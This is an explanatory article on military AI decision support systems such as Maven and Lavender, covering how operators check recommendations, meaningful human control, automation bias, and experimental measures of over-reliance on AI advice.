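# Checking AI recommendations in military decision support: explanations, time pressure and over-reliance

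## What is a military decision support system, and what does its operator do?

A decision support system (DSS) is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations. In armed forces, it may identify an aircraft, rank intelligence reports, suggest a supply route or propose striking a building. The operator, who may be an analyst, a watch officer or a commander, must accept, reject or query what the system offers. Armed forces expect the operator to notice when the system is wrong.

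Military decision support systems date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces their development from decision trees, which specialists wrote by hand, to machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from large sets of examples. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains one way this change made the operator's job harder. A rule-based system always gives the same output for the same input, and someone can look up the rule. A machine-learning system identifies a missile by how closely it matches the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. It can handle cases nobody could write a rule for, but it can also fail in ways its testers did not foresee.

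A DSS gives its output to a person, and no weapon fires unless somebody acts on it. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further human action. Some have existed for decades; Wood and colleagues mention the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars. Other arrangements fall between the two: the machine proceeds by itself, and the operator has only a short time to veto it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that even an operator who must approve each attack can be "ornamental rather than meaningful", so the distinction between a DSS and an autonomous weapon depends on how well the operator reviews the output.

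### What the systems do

Bode divides the uses into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. Descriptive systems collect and organise data, for instance by merging radar tracks, drone video and intercepted messages on one map, or by marking vehicles in a satellite image. Predictive systems estimate what will happen, and prescriptive systems advise on what to do. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed mostly American products and found all three types, often in one package. Their list includes spotting unusual ship movements, planning resupply, matching weapons to targets, drafting courses of action (alternative plans for a commander to choose from) and forecasting political unrest. They advise being especially suspicious of forecasts about human behaviour. Even the weather, which follows known physical laws and is closely measured, can be reliably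 predicted only a week or so ahead.

The more a system advises rather than describes, the more its operator has to check. In one ICRC example, the system classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. In another, it gives 85 percent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank, labels it a threat and recommends long-range artillery. An operator can check the first output against the picture. The second contains at least three claims, about what the vehicle is, whether it threatens anyone and which weapon suits it, and the picture directly helps the operator check only what the vehicle is.

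The best documented system is the American Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). By early December, Poland had given Palantir a $300 million contract for military decision-making software (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

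*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes Ukraine's Delta as a system that gathers battlefield sensor data in one place, lets soldiers query it and supplies recommendations. Israel's Lavender combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score, and ranks individuals for possible attack. Accounts differ on how much checking its operators did. Gospel does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other structures.

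Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text that answer in ordinary prose, are the main recent addition. In Maven they let an analyst ask questions in plain English, search uploaded documents and request possible courses of action. A former Maven technology chief, cited by CSIS, says they can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image-recognition models. Users can build their own assistants and small tools with them. An unnamed official credited LLMs with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS does not explain how that estimate was made, and much of the public information about these functions comes from Palantir or from people who worked on the programme.

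Probasco and colleagues objected in 2024 to early products of this sort, which vendors presented as something like an all-purpose "battle buddy". If one chat window is used to identify units, analyse intelligence and send commands to a drone, an operator cannot easily tell which of those tasks anyone has tested. The model behind the window may also change. Anthropic's Claude was the first LLM in Maven, but the Pentagon and the company fell out over limits on its use. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that all Maven work had moved off Claude months before and that users found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and several open-weight models, and that application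 developers choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). An operator who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to learn this again for the next.

### Why armed forces want them

Sensors produce far more than people can look at. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that staff once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

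Some militaries also turn to AI because they are short of people. Bode notes that Japan and the United Kingdom, among others, struggle to recruit and keep personnel and see AI as a partial remedy. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. That earlier cell is widely considered the most efficient in US military history, and it had more than 2,000 staff.

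The comparison is between an exercise with practice targets and a war. It covers output and headcount but not how many wrong identifications either cell let through. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but its evidence is also about speed and staffing. Many of the 2,000 presumably spent their days moving data between systems, and few people would want to bring that work back. But each hand-over gave somebody a chance to notice an old date or a strange coordinate.

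Officials most readily cite speed as the reason for using these systems. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS, and 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Pentagon's AI chief. Probasco reports that Army leaders also want to be able to make 1,000 decisions in one hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If twenty people divided those decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and can now be done by one person in four hours, or about 14 seconds a strike. He denied that AI picks the targets, so the comparison is reassuring only if other people have already examined each target carefully.

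### One recommendation, from image to approval

The following fictional example shows what an operator receives. Its steps are in the same order as in the descriptions of Maven by CSIS and Probasco, in which a model puts a yellow box round a possible target, a person validates the label, the software ranks the available weapons and the chain of command approves the strike. In the example, a walled compound stands on the edge of a town. The military database records it as a vehicle depot, with 90 percent confidence, and the newest image is three years old.

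| Step | Who acts | What they have in front of them | What does not reach the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An image-recognition model | The three-year-old satellite image | Other labels with lower scores, such as "warehouse" |
| Validation | An image analyst | The image and its date, a box round two long sheds, "vehicle depot, 90 percent" | The analyst's reasons and doubts; the record keeps only "confirmed" |
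| Target list | A targeting officer | One line with coordinates and "vehicle depot, confirmed, 90 percent" | The image and its date, which are two clicks away |
| Choice of weapon | An operations planner | A ranked list of aircraft and launchers, with distance, fuel and time to strike | Any option outside the list, such as sending a drone to look again |
| Approval | A commander | A map, "vehicle depot, 90 percent", the top-ranked aircraft, and buttons to approve or reject | The firing unit receives the coordinates and the order |

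Everyone here may have done their job properly. The analyst was right that the picture shows a depot, and the planner chose a suitable aircraft. But nobody was assigned to check whether the place is still a depot, and although the commander could ask, nothing on the screen indicates a need to. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's investigation of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, likewise found that the Pentagon had used outdated data.

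The 90 percent figure makes matters worse because a commander is likely to take it as a nine-in-ten chance that the compound is a depot today. It measures how well the shapes in the image match the depots in the model's training data, and that match becomes a poorer guide to what the compound is now with every month since the satellite passed over. Even for the day of the photograph, the figure is less reliable the less this region resembles the places where the training images were taken. Probasco and colleagues note that software trained to identify flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

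The ICRC describes the wider problem as a merging of steps. One system may now produce a single output that combines judgements separate people once made, and the operator can only approve or reject the whole. The decision about the depot then becomes a decision about whether to trust the system, and it gets harder as the system does more of the work.

The older process lost information too. Analysts consulted disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another, and Probasco calls the manual process inefficient and open to error at every stage. In a fused system the date of the image is at least available to the commander, and a designer could put it beside the label with almost no effort. Maven already adjusts its display to the user's role and clearance. Much of what the commander in the example lacks is missing because of how the screen was designed, but only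 a new source, such as a fresh image, could show what happened at the compound after the satellite passed.

### Explanations, reliance and bias

An explanation is information shown with a recommendation about why the system made it or what it is based on. For the depot, it might read "two long sheds and rows of parked lorries, in one image from three years ago". Transparency is a broader term for how much the interface shows of the system's goals, reasoning, data and uncertainty. For the depot, that would include the lower-scoring label "warehouse" and the absence of any newer image.

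Suppose the army left the compound two years ago and a grain merchant now rents the sheds. A commander who approves the strike has accepted a wrong recommendation, which is over-reliance. Rejecting the recommendation when the compound is still a depot is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. An operator cannot achieve it by being generally trusting or generally suspicious, since the first habit leads to over-reliance and the second to under-reliance.

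Two other terms describe tendencies that can lead to these outcomes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms of the resulting error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on bad guidance, as when the commander strikes the grain store because the software labelled it a depot. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because no alert came, as when nobody examines a real depot across the river because the software never put a box round it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the evidence shows that it is better than the alternative.

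We cannot tell from an outcome alone whether automation bias caused it. A commander might ask for the image, read the date, order a drone flight, see lorries delivering grain, mistake them for army transport and approve the strike. This is over-reliance as defined here, because the commander accepted a wrong recommendation, but automation bias had little to do with it. Another commander might approve the same strike in four seconds without opening the record, and the log entry would be the same.

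## When does a human check of a recommendation count as meaningful?

A check is meaningful if it has a real chance of finding a wrong recommendation and changing what happens. The commander who approved the strike on the grain store in four seconds left an approval in the log but was almost certain to miss the error. More time alone might not have helped, because nothing on the screen contradicted the label.

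At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023, Neil Davison of the ICRC told a panel that a meaningful check requires the operator to have time to deliberate, a way to cross-check the output against other information, and enough knowledge of the system's limits to challenge it (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). It also follows from the definition above that the operator must have the authority to refuse, and that a refusal must change the outcome.

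### What happens when one condition is missing

A commander deciding whether to strike the depot that has become a grain store might have a drone that could get there in fifteen minutes, know how old images mislead, and be free to reject the strike. None of this helps if the commander has only 14 seconds, the average implied by Palantir's figures for planning 1,000 strikes. Bode notes that operators of some air defence systems have only seconds to authorise fire, too little time to assess the target critically. How much time is enough depends on how much time and effort an operator needs to find out whether a recommendation is right. Reading the date of the image takes a few seconds, but checking with the drone takes at least fifteen minutes.

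A lack of time also affects who is at fault. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss evidence that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target from the Lavender system. They argue that if the analysts could not reasonably have verified the targets, the resulting deaths should be attributed to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not to automation bias. Whoever set the pace would then be at fault.

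If the commander has an hour but no drone to take a new image, he or she can reopen the existing image, ask the analyst again and look up the compound in the database, but all three checks rely on the same photograph. They will make the commander more confident without improving the decision. One way to judge a source is to ask whether it would look different if the recommendation were wrong. A new image would pass this test, unlike a second reading of the old one. The number of sources connected to a system is a poor guide to how well a recommendation can be checked, because a particular label may depend on only one of them.

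Suppose the drone does fly, and its video shows men loading lorries, a scene three times as likely at a grain store as at a military depot. The commander's conclusion depends on how well they understand the 90 percent. A commander who takes it as the chance that the compound is a depot today starts from odds of 9 to 1. The video reduces those odds to 3 to 1, so the commander still thinks a depot is 75 percent likely. Another commander, who knows that the figure describes a match with an old photograph, starts from even odds and puts the chance of a depot at 25 percent after seeing the same video.

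Panel members differed on how much users must understand about a system. Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, said that users who cannot explain how a system arrived at a decision are not properly engaged and may follow it blindly. That standard is difficult to meet with a neural network, because even its developers often cannot explain a particular output. Davison's condition is more realistic, because people can learn where a system fails without knowing how it works internally. In the depot example, it would be enough to know that the label is only as current as the image. Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales added that a system's limits shift as circumstances change, and that engineers are trying to build in warnings for when it may be less reliable.

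A commander may lack real authority to reject a recommendation even where the rules grant it. If an approval takes one click and a rejection takes a written justification and a call to headquarters, a commander who is unsure will tend to approve. A rejected strike may also still happen, because the compound may return to the target list the next morning without the reason for the refusal, and another officer may approve it. Bode mentions the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of people whom others still identify as the main decision-makers, although they had little influence on the decision.

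Armed forces can also meet all five conditions on paper by spreading them over several people. In the depot example, the image analyst saw the date, but the authority lay with the commander, who had not seen it. Even a person who meets all five conditions may not check the recommendation. The conditions give operators the opportunity to catch an error, and finding out whether they use it requires measurement.

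### From control to interaction

The word "meaningful" entered this debate from discussions of autonomous weapons, in which diplomats and researchers asked whether a person kept "meaningful human control". At first they focused on the last stage of targeting, when a weapon is released. Bode describes how they sorted systems by whether a person must authorise each attack ("in the loop"), can only supervise and veto ("on the loop") or has no part in it ("off the loop").

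A DSS easily passes a test of that kind, because a person always takes the last step. The depot strike had a human in the loop throughout, but the mistake was introduced with the image, long before the commander saw anything. Bode objects that focusing on the end of the process draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data. Some researchers have responded by extending the idea of control to a system's whole life, from development and testing to evaluation after use.

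On the REAIM panel, Klaudia Klonowska of the Asser Institute, a Dutch research centre for international law, criticised the concept of human control itself. She argued that it assumes a person who stands above the machine and judges independently of it, when in practice nobody can separate the person's influence on the decision from the machine's. The concept also tends to treat control as a yes-or-no question, as if meeting certain conditions ensured it. An officer with one hour will work with the same system quite differently from one with five.

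Her criticism also applies to the five conditions above. They are matters of degree, and a check that was adequate on a quiet day may not be during an offensive. But somebody has to decide whether a particular check is good enough, and a list at least shows them what to look for. Davison, on the same panel, still valued the focus on human control as an anchor for legal and ethical duties.

Researchers who share Klonowska's doubts speak of human-machine interaction instead. Bode uses the term "distributed agency" to mean that the capacity to decide and act arises from people and software working together, in a balance that varies by practice. Bode advises armed forces to work out where that balance lies in each of their practices and whether they want it there. Giving software the larger role may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. The advice is sensible, but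 it leaves open how to measure the balance.

Van Diggelen's suggestions on the panel are easier for a designer to use. A system could present several courses of action with the advantages and drawbacks of each, instead of only the one with the highest score. For the compound, one drawback of striking now would be that nobody has seen it for three years. He warned that too much information leaves no time to consider it, so explanations have to be brief. He also thought a system may calculate the risk to troops or the chance of success, but that weighing one against the other is the commander's job.

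He compared working with an AI system to working with a new employee, who gets a little more freedom after each task done well. Trust built this way can be misplaced. When the model is replaced, as happened in Maven, the operator may trust the new one because the old one did well. Even if the system stays the same, it may have gained the operator's trust by doing well on recent, sharp images and then be given an old one.

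### The case for deferring to a reliable system

Having a person check each recommendation takes time, and reviewers make mistakes of their own. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, cite an example from earlier research in which a machine is right 99 percent of the time and a person 50 percent. A person who overrules that machine will usually turn a right answer into a wrong one, and would do better to accept every recommendation.

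Schemmer and colleagues explain that whether a person should defer to an AI system depends on the kind of errors it makes. If the errors have no pattern a person could recognise, the person should always follow the system when it does better than they do on average, and never when it does worse. Checking individual recommendations helps only if some errors are systematic, so that a person can learn to spot them.

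The philosopher James Fritz (2024), whom Wood and colleagues cite for a general defence of deferring to a DSS under certain conditions, addresses a moral objection that greater accuracy cannot answer. As the abstract of his *Deference to Opaque Systems and Morally Exemplary Decisions* describes it, the objection is that even if following a system were known to lead reliably to the right action, the decision would not come from an appreciation of what makes the action right, or from moral virtue. One possible answer is that the people affected by the decision have more at stake. The grain merchant presumably cares more about whether a bomb falls on the sheds than about the moral quality of the decision.

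Jovchevski and colleagues disagree. They argue that deferring to a system's output despite having noticed evidence against it interferes with operators' ability to act as autonomous agents and with their duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. This argument does not apply to a commander who has good test results, sees nothing that contradicts the recommendation and accepts it. *Bearing the Moral Weight* argues more broadly that people are responsible for one another, and that outsourcing this responsibility to AI in high-stakes cases risks degrading human dignity.

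These replies would hold even against a perfect system, but they do not settle how many additional wrong strikes we should accept for the sake of human judgement. Doubts about reliability are harder to answer for someone who defends deferring to the system. Pavlin told the REAIM panel that showing a system to be right 99.9 percent of the time would require testing it in almost all possible situations. An average can also hide a weakness. A model may be right about 99 percent of recent images but only half of old ones, and a person can easily notice how old an image is.

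Deferring to the system seems reasonable when it has a tested record on the task and mistakes do little harm, as in ranking routine supply runs. The case for deferring is weak when the system recommends a strike based on a three-year-old photograph. Someone still has to check whether the testing covered cases like the one at hand, though this is quicker than examining the target from scratch.

### Why approval rates and trust scores do not measure checking

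An armed force can easily count how often its operators approve recommendations, but the approval rate is hard to interpret. Careless operators with a poor system could produce the same 97 percent rate as careful operators with an excellent one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Eight measured how often people agreed with the advice, and eight measured how often people changed their decision after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure takes account of whether the advice was right.

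Questionnaires about trust have a different weakness. They measure an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, and Schemmer and colleagues note that one can occur without the other. A client may distrust a bank adviser, for example, and still conclude that following the advice is the best option. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported more trust agreed with an AI system's advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so trust scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in agreement. People who used the underlying evidence reported lower trust. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A high trust score should therefore perhaps concern a commander who wants subordinates to check recommendations.

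Schemmer and colleagues propose a measure based on what people do. Each participant first decides alone, then sees the advice, and then makes a final decision. From the cases in which the first decision and the advice disagree, they calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the person was wrong at first, the advice was right and the person switched to it, divided by all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
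- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the person was right at first, the advice was wrong and the person resisted it, divided by all cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose an analyst labels vehicles in satellite images with the help of an AI system. In 50 cases the analyst's first label is wrong and the system's is right, and the analyst switches in 30 of them, which gives a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 60 percent. In another 20 cases the analyst's first label is right and the system's is wrong, and the analyst keeps it in 15 of them, which gives a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 75 percent. An analyst who always switched to the system's label would have an RAIR of 100 percent and an RSR of 0 percent, and one who never switched would have the reverse.

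They tested the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. Participants who saw only the advice had an RAIR of 30 percent and an RSR of 72 percent, so their main problem was ignoring good advice. Among those who also saw which words had influenced the system, the RAIR was higher, at 39 percent, but the RSR hardly differed. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so the trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in reliance.

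Combining the two kinds of success into one score can hide how often people reject wrong advice, which matters most for a check. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The overall gain must have come from people accepting right advice more often. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised the RAIR compared with explanations that highlighted features, but lowered the RSR compared with no explanation.

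Schemmer and colleagues exclude from the two rates any case in which the person and the system agree from the start, because no one can tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgement. If the commander looks at the old photograph, decides that it shows a depot and then sees the label "vehicle depot", the resulting strike affects neither rate, even though it is still over-reliance. Operators and systems that draw on the same outdated source will often make the same mistake, so an armed force also needs to count all the wrong recommendations its operators accept.

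The three-step procedure also differs from most military screens, which show the label from the beginning. Deciding first may make people think harder, which would make the rates better in the laboratory than in an operations room. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants.

### Two reviewers

Counting the errors that get through requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, for instance because testers planted them. In a hypothetical test, reviewers A and B each examine the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. B is more suspicious and rejects 70 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. The table also includes two reviewers who check nothing. One approves everything, and the other rejects 160 recommendations at random, for which the table shows average results.

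| | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Correct decisions | Wrong approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 20 | 10 | 910 | 80 | 97% |
| Reviewer B | 70 | 90 | 880 | 30 | 84% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 | 100% |
| Rejects at random | 16 | 144 | 772 | 84 | 84% |

B and the random reviewer have the same approval rate, but B catches more than four times as many errors. We cannot calculate an RAIR or RSR for anyone from the table, because we do not know what A and B would have decided without the system.

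A makes more correct decisions than B. B makes fewer than even the colleague who approves everything, so someone who looked only at accuracy would take B off the job. Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate when a person with advice performs better than either the person or the system alone. If performance means the number of correct decisions, B fails that test, because the system alone gets 900 right. But B lets through 50 fewer wrong recommendations than A, while rejecting 80 more right ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and Schemmer and colleagues also say the required level of reliance should depend on the task.

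Suppose a wrong rejection does 1 unit of harm and a wrong approval does *c* units. A's errors then do 80*c* + 10 units of harm, and B's do 30*c* + 90. The two totals are equal when *c* is 1.6, and B is the better reviewer when *c* is higher. If a wrong approval is ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the totals are 810 units for A, 390 for B and 1,000 for approving everything. If both errors are equally harmful, the totals are 90 for A, 120 for B and 100 for approving everything.

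For the compound, a wrong approval may kill the merchant and everyone working in the sheds, while a wrong rejection leaves a depot standing until someone looks again. Almost anyone would choose B. Adding a "look again" button beside "reject" would strengthen the case for B, because a mistaken doubt would then usually lead only to a drone flight. On a ship whose system warns of an incoming missile, however, wrongly rejecting the warning may lose the ship, while wrongly approving it may only waste an interceptor over empty sea. Once *c* falls below 0.5, approving everything does less harm than using either reviewer. But if the object on the radar could be an airliner, a wrong approval may kill hundreds of people, and B may again be the better choice.

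## Why do operators accept wrong recommendations, and are soldiers different?

Reviewer A in the hypothetical test accepted 80 of 100 wrong recommendations. People in experiments have done almost as badly even when they could see the right answer. In the best-known demonstration, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes how the experiment worked.

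Each student faced a screen with four panels. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. For half of the students, the fourth panel showed messages from an automated aid about when these events happened and what to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The students could therefore check the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen.

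The session contained 100 events. The aid gave the right instruction for 88, no instruction for six and a wrong instruction for six. Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, or 41 percent. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events, or 3 percent. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

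Students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.7 right responses out of 100 against 83.7. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the omission errors should cause alarm about the design of modern cockpits, but the experiment gives more cause for alarm about the students' checking than about the aid. A student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88. The real students caught between five and six of the aid's twelve faults but got five of the other 88 events wrong, so their judgement added less than one right response.

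### Where the attention goes

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both kinds of error largely by attention. Operators with several tasks pay less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling and more to those they must do themselves. On this account, the problem appears mainly when tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and does not go away with practice alone. An operator may even look straight at a gauge that contradicts the machine without taking in what it means.

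The account fits the simulator, where the joystick task never stopped. It also fits an operations room, where a watch officer may be answering a radio call and writing a log entry when a new label appears. One of Skitka's results is harder to explain this way. If the students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the students without it, but they did not, and they did not find the work easier either. Perhaps they saved too few glances to improve their tracking, or perhaps they did not use the spare attention for anything in particular.

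Alberdi et al. (2009) object to "complacency" as the standard explanation. They argue that it often seems natural when the real cause is how people make decisions under uncertainty, which depends on the case, the operator's skill and the design of the computer's help. An image analyst who cannot tell whether a blurred shape is a lorry or a launcher, and who knows that the software is usually right, has good reason to count its label as evidence. If the label is wrong, the analyst will make an error without being lazy or distracted.

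### When a system is nearly always right

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently highly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the two systems differ in consistency as well as accuracy. Occasional periods of poor performance remind users that a system can fail, which may be why they keep checking it.

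Operators also have a reason to check less as a system improves, because each check is less likely to find an error. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80 percent of wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an operator finds an error about every 12 checks, or once an hour. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding an error takes about 125 checks, or more than ten hours. Those ten hours are worthwhile if they prevent the bombing of a grain store, but for nearly all of that time the operator finds nothing wrong.

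A more accurate system can still be safer even if its operators miss a larger share of its errors. If operators miss 40 percent of the errors of a system that is right 90 percent of the time, 40 errors get past them in 1,000 recommendations. If they miss 90 percent of the errors of a system that is right 99 percent of the time, only nine do. But the operators of the second system catch just one error in ten, so they add little to its safety, and an armed force cannot count on them to catch the system's errors.

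People can follow a system too readily without overestimating it. Skitka's students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 percent, when it was 94 percent for both announcements and instructions. According to the report's correlations, students who estimated more faults made somewhat fewer errors, although Skitka's commentary describes the opposite relation. Knowing that the aid was fallible did not make the average student check the gauges.

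### The first answer on the screen

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Given a ranked list, the planner in the depot example will naturally ask whether anything is wrong with the aircraft at the top. A planner who started without a list might instead ask what to do about the compound.

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, applied this concern to military command and control in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She warned that once operators accept a computer's solution as correct, they may disregard contradictory information or not look for it. A deadline makes them even less likely to look. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she wrote that full automation often suits rigid tasks with a low probability of failure. Military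 targeting is seldom that kind of task. Circumstances change after the system makes its calculation, and an operator who stays with the computed answer may never learn of the change.

Failing to look for conflicting information is a different error from seeing it and disregarding it, and Skitka designed several later experiments to tell the two apart. A reason to look, or a screen that puts the gauge beside the instruction, can help a person who never opens the gauge display, but not one who sees the gauge and believes the computer anyway. In the depot example, printing the image's date next to the label would help only a commander who would otherwise not have checked the date.

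Asking operators afterwards does not reliably show which failure occurred. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described how they had decided what to do, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A commander who approved a strike because of a false label might likewise sincerely recall military lorries that were never in the yard.

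### Who feels responsible

Some people check less because they feel that checking is no longer their job. Skitka asked the students with the aid how far it had allowed them to off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and of commission (0.66). The second correlation means that the feeling accounted for about 44 percent of the variation in how often students followed wrong instructions. That is a strong relation for a questionnaire, but the students answered after the session, so some may have followed the aid for other reasons and then concluded that they had handed it responsibility.

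Adding a second person may not reduce these errors. Skitka tested this with 144 students in the same simulator, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The researchers told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring, and gave the co-pilot multiplication problems to represent other work. The difference in errors between pairs and students working alone was no larger than chance would explain. Across all groups, individuals and pairs missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The arithmetic kept the co-pilots busy, so a second person with nothing else to do might have helped. But few headquarters have such a person, and the five people who handled the depot recommendation each had their own task too.

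The same experiment compared three ways of training the crews. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, another that they must, and a third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, against 3.31 for the group taught that they must verify and 3.84 for the group taught that they could. Only the lesson about errors made a significant difference. Adding "Verify" to every instruction on the screen changed nothing. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, perhaps because a wrong instruction can remind a trained person of the lesson, while nothing does so when the aid gives no instruction.

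Accountability has a similarly mixed record. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in Mosier, Skitka and Heers's study. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues noticed this only when they went back over the data, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If the feeling does matter, commanders have a problem, because it is much easier to order people to be accountable than to make them feel accountable.

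Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe another motive, which they call moral buffering and trace to Cummings. A soldier who kills the wrong person after following a machine can share the blame with the machine and with whoever ordered its use, rather than live with the guilt of having acted on their own judgement. Deferring to the system therefore protects operators, often without their being aware of it. More time and a clearer screen would do little about this, because the problem is not a lack of information.

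### A little knowledge of AI

Most of these findings come from students and civilian pilots. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) used a military task and a much larger survey sample of 9,000 adults, with 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia.

The respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary's, by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten real rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds each time and some of the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. The respondents could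 then keep their first answer or switch.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index switched their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a modest background and fell to 16 percent at the top. With familiarity alone, which largely meant having heard about AI from friends or the news, the rate rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot can judge when to question it.

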